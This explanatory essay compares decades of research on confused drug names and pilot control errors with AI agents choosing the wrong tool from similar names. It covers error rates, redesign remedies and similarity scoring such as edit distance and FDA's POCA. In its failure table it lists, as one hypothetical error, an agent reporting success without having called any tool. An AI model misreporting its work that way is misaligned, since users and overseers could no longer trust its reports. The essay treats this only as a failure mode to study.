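# What research on confused drug names teaches about AI agents choosing the wrong tool

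## How people pick a drug and how an agent picks a tool

Hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety, and hydralazine treats high blood pressure. Both names have eleven letters, and they differ in only three. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) cites the pair as one that clinicians still confuse even though they know it is confusing.

Notification-send-user and notification-send-channel are a similar pair from software. Both are tools, the functions that an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task in steps) calls to do its work. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a late 2025 post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the pair as an example of names associated with wrong choices. Judging by the names, one tool messages a single person and the other posts to everybody in a channel,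 so an agent that picks the wrong one could send a private note to a whole department.

Researchers in medicine and human factors engineering (the study of how people work with equipment) have gathered evidence on confused drug names for decades, while developers of AI agents have faced wrong tool choices for only a few years. How much of the older evidence applies to agents depends on how closely an agent's choice of tool resembles a person's choice of drug.

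### Wrong-drug errors

A wrong-drug error happens when someone prescribes, dispenses or gives a patient a different drug from the one intended. Some definitions are narrower. *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* (Karet, 2023) counts only cases in which the patient receives a drug other than the one prescribed, which excludes cases in which a doctor orders the wrong drug. When people believe that similar names caused a wrong-drug error, they call it a look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) error.

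The error can happen at several stages. A doctor can pick the wrong line on an order screen. Galanter and colleagues recorded two cases in which a prescriber started an order for hydralazine, dropped it when the computer prompted for a diagnosis, and ordered hydroxyzine within five minutes. A pharmacist or technician can take the wrong bottle from the shelf, and a nurse can give the wrong tablet at the bedside. The news article *Too many look alike sound alike drug names* says that 65% of more than 25,000 reported mix-ups between similar names began at dispensing. The reports were voluntary, however, and every drug passes through a pharmacy, so the figure mostly reflects where there are many chances to err and where staff notice errors.

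The usual estimate is about one wrong drug per thousand prescriptions. *TOP-MEDS CERT* (Lambert, Abrams and colleagues, 2017), the final report of a US research centre on medication safety, puts the rate at 0.13%, based on studies that observed dispensing in outpatient pharmacies. With 3.9 billion prescriptions dispensed in the US in 2009, that is around 5 million wrong-drug errors a year. If 6.5% of them matter clinically, about 325,000 people a year face possible harm. Galanter and colleagues also give a rate of "at least one per thousand" for hospital inpatients.

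Flynn, Dorris and colleagues (2002) sent investigators to 50 pharmacies in six cities to compare the contents and label of each new prescription with the doctor's written order. They inspected 5,784 prescriptions and found 91 errors of all kinds, or 1.57%, more than half of them in the labelling. A later meta-analysis, *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy*, found a pooled rate of 1.6% worldwide. Wrong drugs are perhaps one in twelve dispensing errors. The pharmacies that agreed to take part may have been unusually careful, and staff may work differently with an observer in the room. The method also misses cases where the doctor wrote the wrong name, because observers check the bottle against the written order.

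Individual drugs can also differ enormously from the average. Lambert and colleagues reviewed all 16 orders for cycloserine, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, at one Chicago hospital system over more than six years. Eleven of them should apparently have been for cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. Doctors there prescribed cyclosporine roughly a thousand times as often as cycloserine. Ten of the 11 were entries in a patient's medication history and led to no new prescription. In the other case, the patient received cycloserine for four months.

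### A tool call, step by step

A tool reaches the model as text: a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters, which are the blanks to fill in, such as a recipient and a message. Before the task starts, the agent's software puts these definitions into the model's context, the text that the model takes into account when it writes. The tools whose definitions are in the context make up the tool menu. In one set-up that Anthropic describes, five services put 58 tools on the menu, 35 of them from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the definitions took up about 55,000 tokens before anyone had typed a request. (Some systems search a catalogue first and show the model only the tools found.)

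A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, and the model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything in the context so far. The software then takes either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The probability of a whole tool name is therefore a product,

$$P(\text{name}) = p(t_1 \mid c)\; p(t_2 \mid c, t_1) \cdots p(t_n \mid c, t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1}),$$

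where $c$ is the context and $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ are the tokens of the name. If two names start with the same tokens, the first factors are the same for both and cancel out of the ratio between them. Assuming that "notification-send-" splits into the same tokens in both names, the choice between the two tools comes down to what the model writes next, "user" or "channel". The odds at that point depend on the rest of the context, meaning the request, the two descriptions and any reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

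After the tool's name, the model writes the arguments, which are the values for the tool's parameters. Separate software then reads this text, looks up the tool by name, runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The software can reject a name that isn't on the list of available tools or an argument of the wrong type, but it can't check whether the tool suits the task. In a hospital, a pharmacist and a nurse can each question the doctor's order before the patient gets the drug. A plain tool call runs without that kind of review unless a developer has added a check.

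Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The operator of a service writes an MCP server that lists the service's tools in a common format, and any agent that supports the protocol can connect to the server and load the list.

An agent connected to several servers chooses from a single list of tools, whose developers may never have seen each other's tool names. In *Writing effective tools for agents*, Anthropic's engineers expect agents to have access to dozens of servers and hundreds of tools, and they report that agents can get confused when tools overlap in function or have a vague purpose. They suggest starting each tool's name with its service, as in asana_search and jira_search.

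The company, a national naming council and a World Health Organization programme must all agree on a new generic drug name in the US. Karet reports that the council's staff have screened candidates with similarity-scoring software since 2018. But of 142 generic names on the two main US lists of confusable pairs, 63% date from before 1980, decades before that screening began. MCP has no comparable review of tool names, although a developer who assembles an agent's list of tools can often rename them, which a pharmacist cannot do with a drug.

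### Ways a tool call can fail

Choosing the wrong tool is one of several ways an agent can fail. The table uses the example of a user who wants the agent to message one colleague.

| Failure | Example | Nearest drug error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong existing tool | The agent calls notification-send-channel | Wrong drug |
| Invented tool | The agent calls notification-send-person, which is not on the menu | An order for a drug that does not exist |
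| Right tool, wrong arguments | The agent calls notification-send-user with another colleague's ID | Wrong dose or wrong patient |
| Needless call | The agent sends the message twice | A dose nobody ordered |
| Omitted call | The agent reports success without having called anything | A missed dose |

The subject here is the wrong-tool error in the first row, in which the agent calls a tool that exists but does not fit the task at that step. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models detect and repair their own errors, makes the same distinctions among the first three rows.

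Invented tools deserve separate treatment because they are easy to catch and seem to have a different cause from wrong-tool errors. When a model invents a tool, the software finds no tool of that name and returns an error. A developer can also rule out invented tools altogether by restricting the model's output to names on the menu, but this doesn't prevent wrong-tool errors, because the wrong tool is on the menu too. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, studied models of up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, not a tool's parameters) and attribute invented names to naming habits from training. If so, the model writes a name that fits those habits, and the error need not involve a second tool on the menu.

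Published error counts often don't preserve these distinctions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, lists the seven error types of an earlier scheme called ToolScan. They include too few calls, repeated calls, three kinds of faulty argument and invented function names, but there is no separate type for choosing an existing tool that doesn't fit the task. Another scheme described in the synthesis puts wrong tools in the same category as unproductive repeated calls. Totals from schemes like these don't show how often agents choose the wrong tool.

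There is also no agent counterpart to the one-per-thousand pharmacy figure. Anthropic names wrong tool selection and incorrect parameters as the most common failures, "especially when tools have similar names", but gives no counts. Albayaydh and colleagues find that models now do comparatively well at picking a function for a single request but considerably worse over many turns. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the best of three commercial models from 2025 chose the right tool in 83.3% of 105 cases. This result does not show that agents err more than a hundred times as often as pharmacies, because such tests are designed to be hard and count wrong answers of every kind, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

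### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists distinguish slips, in which a person carries out a right intention wrongly, from mistakes, in which a person carries out a wrong intention as planned. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action the person did not intend, and sets aside errors in choosing goals and making decisions. The book chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* defines a mistake as a departure from a suitable route to the goal.

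Nurses interviewed for *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* described both slips and mistakes. In one slip, a busy, experienced nurse gave a patient co-codamol, which he had taken since admission, although his prescription had just changed to codeine and she had seen the new name. This resembles what Norman calls a capture error, in which a more familiar sequence of actions takes over from the intended one. His example is a driver who means to stop for fish but ends up at home without any. In one mistake, a newly qualified nurse misunderstood how many doses a patient could have in a day and acted on that belief. The nurses described thirteen slips and five mistakes, but the sample is small and they could only describe errors they had noticed.

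The two kinds of error need different remedies. More distinctive names might prevent a slip, but they will not help a nurse who has the dosing rule wrong.

Slips and mistakes are harder to tell apart in an agent than in a person. If a model writes that it will message one user and then calls notification-send-channel, that looks like a slip. If it misreads the description and writes that the channel tool is the way to reach one user, that looks like a mistake. Huang and colleagues give two usual causes for wrong-tool errors, a wrong goal and a misunderstanding of what the tool does, and both are mistakes. Their scheme has no obvious place for a model that picks the right tool but writes the other one's name. A model's written reasoning is the natural place to look for such cases, but Anthropic's engineers caution that it is an imperfect guide to the model's choices.

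### Two different readers

A person reading a drug name sees the shapes of its letters, or hears its sounds over a telephone, and then has to remember it for some seconds. A model reading a tool menu receives the text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for entries in its vocabulary, so it doesn't see the letter shapes unless it works from screenshots. Two names that look nearly identical on a label may share few tokens. Capital letters, which draw a person's eye to part of a word, give the model different tokens. A model could plausibly find it harder to distinguish two names that look nothing alike but mean almost the same thing.

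Models also do not tire, and the working conditions that affect pharmacy staff do not affect them. Flynn and colleagues found that pharmacy errors were associated with lighting and with the number of employees available, and that staff caught a smaller share of errors when noise exceeded 75 decibels. But a long task can do comparable damage to a model's performance. Albayaydh and colleagues cite work on web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task was placed inside a long history. Unlike fatigue, this problem goes away as soon as the agent restarts with a fresh context.

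The third difference is that every copy of a model has the same learned parameters. Given the same menu and request, the copies tend to make the same errors, so a confusing pair of names can cause trouble wherever that model runs, and a second copy checking the first is a weaker safeguard than a second pharmacist. This is a difference of degree, because people who share a system share errors too. Of the 176 intercepted drug-name errors that Galanter and colleagues found at one institution, 100 involved a single pair, fluticasone and its nasal form. One advantage of these shared tendencies is that whoever runs the agents can learn a good deal about every copy by testing one before release.

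No study appears to have given clinicians and language models the same confusable names and checked whether they mix up the same ones. The closest work tests only clinicians or only models. In one experiment that Lambert and colleagues report, 18 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians saw or heard 77 drug names under conditions that made them hard to perceive or remember, typed each name and then picked it from a drop-down menu. Researchers could give a model the menu part of that experiment with modest changes, though they would need some substitute for the blurred print and background noise. For now, the case for applying findings about drug names to tools rests on analogy and on any agreement between separate experiments on people and models.

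## Four explanations of a wrong choice

### "Pilot error"

During the Second World War, some American pilots who had landed safely raised the wheels when they meant to raise the wing flaps, which dropped the aircraft onto the runway. In *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, Roscoe (1997) recalls that the term "pilot error" appeared more and more often in accident reports of the time. The term determined who had to prevent the next accident. By custom, engineers were responsible for failed parts and poor maintenance, and the people who selected and trained pilots were responsible for pilots' errors.

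Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at Wright Field in Ohio, disputed this division of responsibility in 1947. They started from the proposition that a great many accidents result directly from how designers build equipment and where they put it in the cockpit (quoted in Walsh, 2022, *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*). They collected 460 accounts of pilots' errors with aircraft controls through interviews and written reports.

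Their companion report on instruments, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), explains how they gathered such accounts. They asked each pilot to describe in detail an error he had made or seen someone else make. They accepted only factual accounts from the pilot concerned or an eyewitness, and all the reports were anonymous.

Pilots made six kinds of control error: they operated the wrong control, adjusted the right one badly, forgot it, moved it in the wrong direction, moved it by accident, or could not reach it. A postwar newspaper article, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, describes an air force study with matching categories. In that study, half of the errors were operating the wrong control, and bad adjustments and forgotten controls each accounted for nearly a fifth. If this was the same study, about 230 of the 460 accounts describe a pilot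 taking one control for another. *The New View of Human Error*, a chapter in Sidney Dekker's guide to investigating accidents, says that pilots confused the flap and landing-gear handles in a large part of the cases.

Pilots reported far fewer mix-ups between instruments. In the companion report, 36 of the 270 errors (13%) involved mistaking one instrument for another or failing to find one. Nineteen of those 36 involved a single pair, the manifold pressure gauge and the tachometer. Similarly, fluticasone and its nasal form dominated the hospital errors that Galanter and colleagues counted.

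Neither set of accounts gives an error rate, because nobody counted how often pilots used each control without trouble. Pilots could also report only the errors they noticed and remembered. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, describes the method as a way to find and define problems and distinguishes it from a controlled experiment.

Nearly all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, said they sometimes made errors with cockpit controls. Removing a few bad pilots would therefore not have solved the problem, although novices may still have erred more often than veterans. Fitts (1947) went further in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, claiming that minor design changes often improve performance more than months of intensive training or careful selection do.

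The categories also seem to apply outside aviation. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the questions to driving and computer use. The categories for control errors applied better than those for instruments, and people made very similar control errors with cars and computers.

### Chapanis's wheel and wedge

Another psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, had already investigated in 1943 why crews of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s kept retracting the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. According to Roscoe, Chapanis immediately noticed that the two controls sat side by side and were usually identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the two controls were set apart and worked in different ways, and its copilots never made this error.

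Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing-gear control and a wedge-shaped end to the flap control. Pilots could then tell the two apart by touch, and the wheel also reminded them what that control did. Roscoe says that crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting the landing gear after landing. The two shapes later became standard worldwide.

This is the best-known success of making confusable things distinct, but the evidence is thin. Roscoe wrote largely from memory and gave no accident counts from before or after the change. The C-47 comparison is also ambiguous because that aircraft's controls differed in both position and operation.

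Joseph Weitz, a psychologist at the Army Air Forces' School of Aviation Medicine, separated the effects of a control's shape and position in experiments that Fitts included in his 1947 volume. Each subject sat at a mock-up of a control column and watched a red light and a green light. The arrangement of the lights indicated which of four controls to pull. A wrong pull turned the lights off for two seconds. After four one-minute trials, Weitz moved the controls, changed the shapes of their handles, or did both, and ran four more trials.

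Subjects lost little when the controls moved but each handle kept its shape and function. They also lost little when the shapes changed and the positions stayed the same. When both changed, performance clearly fell, with a critical ratio of 3.18. (The critical ratio is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and a value of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

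In a second experiment, some subjects had handles that differed in shape and colour, and others had identical handles. After Weitz moved the controls, the subjects with distinct handles did much better (critical ratio 5.56). He then repeated the experiment with the controls behind a screen. This time, moving them hurt performance considerably even when the handles had different shapes, but subjects with distinct handles still did better than those with identical ones, whether the controls had moved or not.

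A distinct handle thus helped less when subjects knew where the control was, because they could mostly ignore its shape. An agent is arguably more like the subjects whose controls had moved, because its menu can change whenever a developer connects another server, and a tool's place in the list is little guide to what the tool does. If so, the wording of names and descriptions could matter more to an agent than handle shapes matter to a pilot in a familiar cockpit.

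### One accident, four remedies

Time's *Aviation Right Pew Wrong Church* describes a later accident at Shannon Airport in Ireland. A Pan American crew had landed a Constellation, and the pilot called for flaps up. The copilot, who had flown many hours in DC-4s, instinctively pulled the lever next to his seat. That lever worked the flaps in a DC-4, but in the Constellation it raised the wheels. A safety lock should have kept the wheels down on the ground, but it did not work, and the aircraft fell seven feet onto the runway. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was damaged beyond repair.

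An investigator could recommend levers that feel different, a common layout for both aircraft, more training for copilots who switch between them, or a more reliable lock. Each remedy fits a different explanation of the error, and each explanation has supporters among people who work on drug errors or on agents.

### Names that are too alike

On this explanation, wrong choices tend to be options that resemble the intended one, so the remedy is to remove the resemblance. A new name protects everyone who uses it afterwards, including people who have never heard of the problem, whereas training has to reach each person separately and people forget it.

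The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2022), a US non-profit, advises hospitals to have practitioners evaluate the name of every new product before stocking it. For names already in use, it recommends Tall Man lettering, which capitalises the letters that differ between two names. The US naming council applies the same reasoning earlier by screening names before they are approved.

For agents, Anthropic reports that putting the service's name at the start or the end of a tool's name had "non-trivial effects" in its evaluations. This is evidence that a model's performance can depend on the form of a name even when the tool is the same. But Anthropic gives no figures, and the effects varied between models, so a naming scheme that helps one model may not help another.

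### A badly arranged choice

Similar names can cause a mix-up only when both options are available, and people can also choose wrongly between options with clear names. Supporters of this explanation would therefore change which options a person or model has and how they find them.

Fitts gives an example from a B-29 bomber flying from Newfoundland to North Africa. Engine number one was backfiring, and the flight engineer, hurrying to fix it, shut down number four. He sat facing the tail, so engine number one was on his right, but its control was on his left. The pilot who told the story called the engineer "a green man" but still blamed the seating, which renaming the engines would not have done much to fix.

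Designers still arrange controls this way. General Aviation News (2019) described a light aircraft whose flap buttons sat next to unguarded engine switches. While setting the flaps on final approach, the pilot touched one of the switches and shut down the engine. The official finding of probable cause nonetheless begins with the pilot accidentally touching the switch.

ISMP recommends that hospitals store drugs with similar names in separate places and avoid open drawers that hold both. It also recommends that ordering systems require at least five letters in a name search, so that fewer similar names appear together on the screen.

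Anthropic's engineers make a similar argument about tools, warning that too many can distract an agent from an efficient strategy. They suggest merging tools that agents use together. For example, one schedule_event tool that finds a free time and books it could replace list_users, list_events and create_event. Merging them prevents a wrong choice among the three and removes distractors, which are tools that look plausible but are wrong for the task.

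### A fault in the chooser

Most people who face a confusing shelf still take the right bottle, so the shelf can't be the whole explanation. A pharmacist who knows what each drug treats and checks it against the patient's condition can catch mix-ups caused by similar spelling. This check also works for pairs that nobody has listed as confusing yet, whereas renaming deals with one pair at a time.

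Fitts preferred redesign but did not give up on training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) lists his three main remedies as training, design and automation. Roscoe thinks better design can produce the largest and most abrupt improvements, but he points out that managers can change selection and training more readily. ISMP recommends teaching staff about confusable names when they start work and every year afterwards. It adds that Tall Man lettering works better for people who know what it is for, so the effect of changing a label depends partly on the reader.

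Huang and colleagues come close to this position for agents, since the two usual causes they give for wrong-tool errors are both faults in the model. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge in a footnote that training the model is another way to improve its use of tools.

The case for changing the chooser is in one respect stronger for agents than for people. A developer can replace the model in every copy of an agent by changing a setting, while a hospital can't replace or retrain its staff that easily. Fitts compared small design changes with months of human training, so his conclusion may not hold where a better chooser is available immediately.

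The main objection to replacing the chooser is that the new one faces the same task. *Perspectives on Human Error* gives the example of Kinnebrook, an astronomer's assistant who lost his job over inaccurate observations. He had to combine what he heard from a pendulum clock with what he saw through a telescope, and dismissing him made that no easier for anyone else. Astronomers made progress by redesigning their methods and tools. ISMP similarly warns hospitals that if nurses are not scanning a product's barcode, managers should check that the barcode is in the system and that the scanner can read it before assuming that the nurses need more education.

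### A missing barrier

People who favour barriers expect wrong choices to continue whatever anyone does about names, menus or training, so they would focus on stopping a wrong choice before it does harm. A barrier works even when nobody knows why the person made the mistake.

Aviation gives this position some support. Decades after Chapanis's shapes became standard, Airbus reports that crews still confuse controls in modern cockpits. As a safety barrier, it relies on the aircraft's systems to cope with such errors. Roscoe argues that machines should monitor people, because people are poor at keeping watch and tend to forget. In medicine, ISMP tells hospitals to stress to staff that scanning barcodes identifies the correct drug more consistently than manual methods.

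Anthropic's engineers discuss barriers only briefly. They recommend strict data models, which reject arguments of the wrong form, and they mention annotations that mark tools capable of destructive changes. An application could use these annotations to recognise a risky call and hold it until a person approves it, but the annotations don't stop anything by themselves.

### Predictions

These explanations can all be partly true, and ISMP recommends measures that follow from each. A hospital that adopted them all at once might see fewer errors without learning which measure had worked. Dekker raises a broader objection in *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47*, arguing that researchers should put less effort into searching for causes of failure and more into understanding how people create safety and how that process breaks down. But someone with a limited budget still has to decide whether to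 spend it on names, menus, models or checks, and the explanations can guide that decision only if they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Names are too alike | Among options that people or models use equally often, similar names get confused more. Changing only the names reduces errors. | Similarity predicts nothing once frequency of use is taken into account, or errors continue under distinct names. |
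| The choice is badly arranged | Separating or removing distractors reduces errors even if every name stays the same. | Errors are as common on a short menu as on a long one, or shortening the menu removes the right option too often. |
| The chooser is at fault | Some people or models err much less than others on the same menu, including on unfamiliar pairs. | Strong and weak choosers make the same errors at the same rate. |
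| A barrier is missing | Wrong choices continue after other improvements, and a check at the moment of action prevents most of the harm. | The check misses the errors that matter, or people routinely bypass it. |

### Where the explanations disagree

Finding that people often confuse similar names does not establish that similarity is the cause. Similar names also tend to sit next to each other in alphabetical lists, as tools with the same prefix do, and neighbours are easy to pick by accident. Frequency of use can also affect the pattern of errors. In the hospital system that Lambert and colleagues studied, cyclosporine was ordered so much more often than cycloserine that even if people rarely picked cycloserine when they meant cyclosporine, those mistakes could account for most of the cycloserine orders. A fair test of similarity has to compare pairs that are equally close on the list and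 equally common.

The most direct test of renaming is to change only the names. This is much easier with agents, since a developer can run the same tasks under two sets of names. But a new name can differ from the old one in meaning as well as spelling, so either could explain an improvement. Chapanis's rubber wheel had the same ambiguity, because it felt different from the wedge and also represented the landing gear. Weitz's handles helped even though they were abstract shapes such as spheres and cubes, so distinctness seems to have some value without added meaning, at least for people.

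Hiding options helps only if it removes the wrong ones and keeps the right one. ISMP's five-letter rule separates hydroxyzine from hydralazine, whose names differ at the fifth letter, but not cycloserine from cyclosporine, which share their first six. A search over tools can also cause a wrong choice by leaving out the tool the agent needs, which forces the agent to do without it or pick a substitute.

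It is harder to tell whether the fault lies in the label or the reader, because changing one can make up for a fault in the other. When Anthropic launched a web search tool, its engineers found that Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to search queries, which made the results worse. They fixed this by improving the tool's description. The error was in an argument, not the choice of tool, but the fix shows that a successful change to the label doesn't prove the label was at fault. A better experiment would give several models the same menu in several wordings. If every model improves with the same wording, the label is probably at fault, but if one model does well with every wording, the fault is more likely in the other models.

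Barriers have a drawback that the other remedies mostly avoid, because a check applies to correct choices as well as wrong ones. About one prescription in a thousand involves the wrong drug, so a check on every prescription covers about 999 correct ones for each error it could catch. The check may still be worthwhile if it takes a second and the error could kill someone. But each false alarm or unreadable barcode gives staff a reason to bypass the check, and a user who has to approve every call an agent makes may soon approve them without reading.

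## Can similarity scores predict which names will be confused?

If resemblance between names causes wrong choices, a program that measures resemblance should pick out the risky pairs before anyone confuses them. US drug regulators have used such programs in name review for years. Agent developers could run the same calculations on tool names in seconds, but the scores are useful only if they predict real errors.

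### Scoring two names

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. A program finds it by filling in a grid. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ letters of name $a$ and the first $j$ letters of name $b$, then

$$D(i,j) = \min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j]\,\},$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two letters differ and 0 if they match. The grid starts from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$, and its last cell holds the answer. Long names have more letters to change, so researchers often divide by the length of the longer name:

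$$S_{\text{edit}} = 1 - \frac{D}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

Hydroxyzine becomes hydralazine when o changes to a, x to l and the second y to a. That is three substitutions in 11 letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/11, or about 0.73.

Another common measure counts bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent letters. If one name has $A$ different bigrams, the other has $B$, and they have $C$ in common, the Dice coefficient is

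$$S_{\text{Dice}} = \frac{2C}{A+B}.$$

Hydroxyzine contains hy, yd, dr, ro, ox, xy, yz, zi, in and ne. Hydralazine contains hy, yd, dr, ra, al, la, az, zi, in and ne. The names share six of their ten letter pairs, which gives a similarity score of 12/20, or 0.60.

Turning notification-send-user into notification-send-channel takes six edits, and the longer name has 25 characters, so the similarity is about 0.76. That is slightly higher than the score for the two drugs, but almost all of it comes from the 18 characters the tool names share at the start. "User" and "channel" alone score 0.14.

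| Pair | Edit distance | Edit similarity | Bigram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| hydroxyzine / hydralazine | 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| notification-send-user / notification-send-channel | 6 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| delete_user / create_user | 4 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| delete_user / remove_account | 11 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The last two rows show that spelling scores don't measure whether two tools do similar things. On both measures, delete_user is much closer to create_user, which does the opposite, than to remove_account, which probably does the same thing. Lee and colleagues instead reserve the label "functional confusion" for tools that do similar jobs, as when a model picks send_sms for a task that needs send_email. If a model picks create_user when someone wants an account deleted, they count it as a failure to understand the request.

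### Lambert's 969 pairs

In *Predicting Look- and Sound-Alike Medication Errors*, Lambert (1997) tested whether spelling similarity scores could be used to identify confusable drug names. He took 969 pairs from published lists of confusable names, such as Percocet and Percodan, and drew another 969 pairs at random from the index of a drug reference book.

Edit distance best separated the listed pairs from the random ones. A rule that flagged every pair at a distance of five or less caught 84% of the listed pairs and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the random ones. The best bigram rule (a score of 0.3 or more) caught 73% with about the same share of false alarms, and the best rule based on three-letter sequences caught 59%. Both the edit-distance rule and the bigram rule would flag hydroxyzine and hydralazine.

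This was a fairly easy test, though. The published lists included some pairs only because experts had judged them confusingly similar, so to some extent the scores were predicting opinions about similarity. Lambert also acknowledges that reported pairs are probably more strikingly alike than unreported ones. Many of the random pairs were very unlikely to be confused, such as "propoxyphene hydrochloride, aspirin, and caffeine" and "slow fe". He did not divide the number of edits by name length, so the difference in length alone puts those two more than 40 edits apart. He also did not match the pairs for how often doctors prescribe the drugs, so the study can't separate the effect of similarity from that of prescribing frequency.

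False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than 1.2% suggests. The probability that a flagged pair is really confusable depends on how common confusable pairs are:

$$P(\text{confusable} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)},$$

where sensitivity is the share of confusable pairs that the rule catches, specificity is the share of harmless pairs that it leaves alone, and $p$ is the share of all pairs that are confusable. By Lambert's count, the 15,000 drug names then in use in the US formed 112,492,500 pairs. A later review of US error reports, which Lambert and colleagues cite, found 3,170 pairs that people had confused. If those were all the confusable pairs, $p$ would be about 0.00003, and only about one flagged pair in 500 would be among them. The true share is presumably higher, since people don't report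 every error, but it would have to be many times higher before most flags were right.

False alarms are more manageable when checking a single new name. Fifteen thousand comparisons would produce roughly 180 of them, which an expert could read through in an afternoon. A spelling score is therefore much more useful for drawing up a shortlist than as the sole basis for accepting or rejecting a name.

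### Adding sound

Kondrak and Dorr (2006), in *Automatic identification of confusable drug names*, tested how well the scores shortlist confusable names. For each of 582 names from a US list of reported confusions, they ranked the other 581 by similarity and checked how many of the name's known partners appeared in the top ten. On average, the top ten included 78% of the partners with names ranked by edit distance divided by length, and 64% with names ranked by bigrams.

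Bigrams did badly partly because the measure ignores their order and gives no credit for partial matches. Verelan and Virilon share no bigrams and score 0, while Xanex and Nexan have the same four bigrams in a different order and score a perfect 1. Kondrak and Dorr designed BI-SIM, a measure that matches bigrams in order, gives half credit when one of the two letters matches, and gives extra weight to the first letter, which was the same in about 74% of the confused pairs and 6.5% of random pairs. BI-SIM found 82% of the partners.

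Zantac and Xanax start with different letters but the same sound. To catch such pairs, Kondrak and Dorr converted names into phonetic symbols and scored them with a program called ALINE, which compares sounds by how a speaker makes them, such as where the mouth narrows and whether the vocal cords vibrate. ALINE alone found 75% of partners on the mixed list, but an average of ALINE and three spelling measures found 86% in the top ten and 91% in the top twenty. Kondrak and Dorr chose that combination after trying others on the same data, so its advantage might be smaller on new names. No combination of spelling and sound measures would help much in catching Coumadin and Avandia, which people have confused in bad handwriting.

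### How the FDA uses the scores

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the brand name of every new prescription drug as part of approving the drug. The FDA's software for comparing names, Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA), builds on Kondrak and Dorr's work. POCA gives each pair of names a spelling score and a sound score out of 100 and averages them. Anyone can now run it for free through the FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* page.

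According to FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020), reviewers search drug databases for every name with a similarity score of at least 55 against the proposed one. Pairs that score 70 or more count as highly similar, and reviewers assume that a difference in strength or dose often won't prevent a mix-up. For pairs that score between 55 and 69, they check whether the names start with the same letter and share a string of at least three letters, and whether the two products come in similar strengths or doses. The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. The low-similarity band ended at 49 in an earlier draft, as Mondaq's article on the draft shows, and now ends at 54.

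POCA is only one part of the review, and the guidance states that "no single test or standard is adequate". FDA staff also take part in small simulations in which they respond to the proposed name. FDA treats an error in these simulations as a warning but does not take the absence of errors as proof of safety. Reviewers also look at error reports for names already in use and compare the proposed name with the names of drugs still awaiting approval, which competing companies can't see.

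Karet ran POCA on 95 pairs of generic names from the two main US lists of confusable drugs. The average score was 69.5. About 94% of the pairs scored at least 55, so the FDA's search would find nearly all of them, but only 48% reached 70. Metformin and metronidazole scored 46. Morphine and hydromorphone, which have been confused with fatal results, scored 56.

For 72% of the individual names, at least one other marketed drug had a higher POCA score than the listed partner. Each name had on average 11 neighbours scoring 70 or more, and dopamine had 52. Staff at the US naming council typically reject candidates with that many, which suggests that the listed names have unusually many similar neighbours. But the score was much worse at predicting which neighbour people would pick by mistake.

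### Common names and crowded neighbourhoods

How often people encounter a name is part of the explanation. In a model of spoken-word recognition by the psychologist Paul Luce, similar words compete, and common words compete more strongly. In simplified form, the probability of hearing word $s$ correctly is

$$P(s) = \frac{m_s f_s}{m_s f_s + \sum_j m_j f_j},$$

where $m_s$ is how well the sound fits the right word, $m_j$ is how well it fits each similar word, and $f$ is how often each word occurs. Suppose a muffled drug name fits the right drug twice as well as its one neighbour, but the neighbour is ten times as common. The listener would hear it correctly only 2 times in 12.

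Lambert, Chang and Gupta (2003), in *Effects of frequency and similarity neighborhoods on pharmacists' visual perception*, found both effects when they showed pharmacists blurry drug names for three seconds each. Forty-five pharmacists misread 61% of 160 typed names, and 37 misread 46% of 156 handwritten ones. Pharmacists read commonly prescribed names more accurately and names with many similar neighbours less accurately. This is better evidence for the confusable-names explanation than the 1997 study, because the analysis accounted for frequency and nobody was picking from an alphabetical list.

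Lambert, Dickey and colleagues, in *Auditory Perception of Drug Names*, ran a listening version with 62 pharmacists, 74 physicians, 70 nurses and 43 lay people. Participants repeated 197 drug names, most of them played over a recording of 20 people talking. About one in seven of the physicians' errors was the name of another real drug. In 91% of the cases where the researchers knew how often doctors prescribed that other drug, it was more common than the drug whose name had been played.

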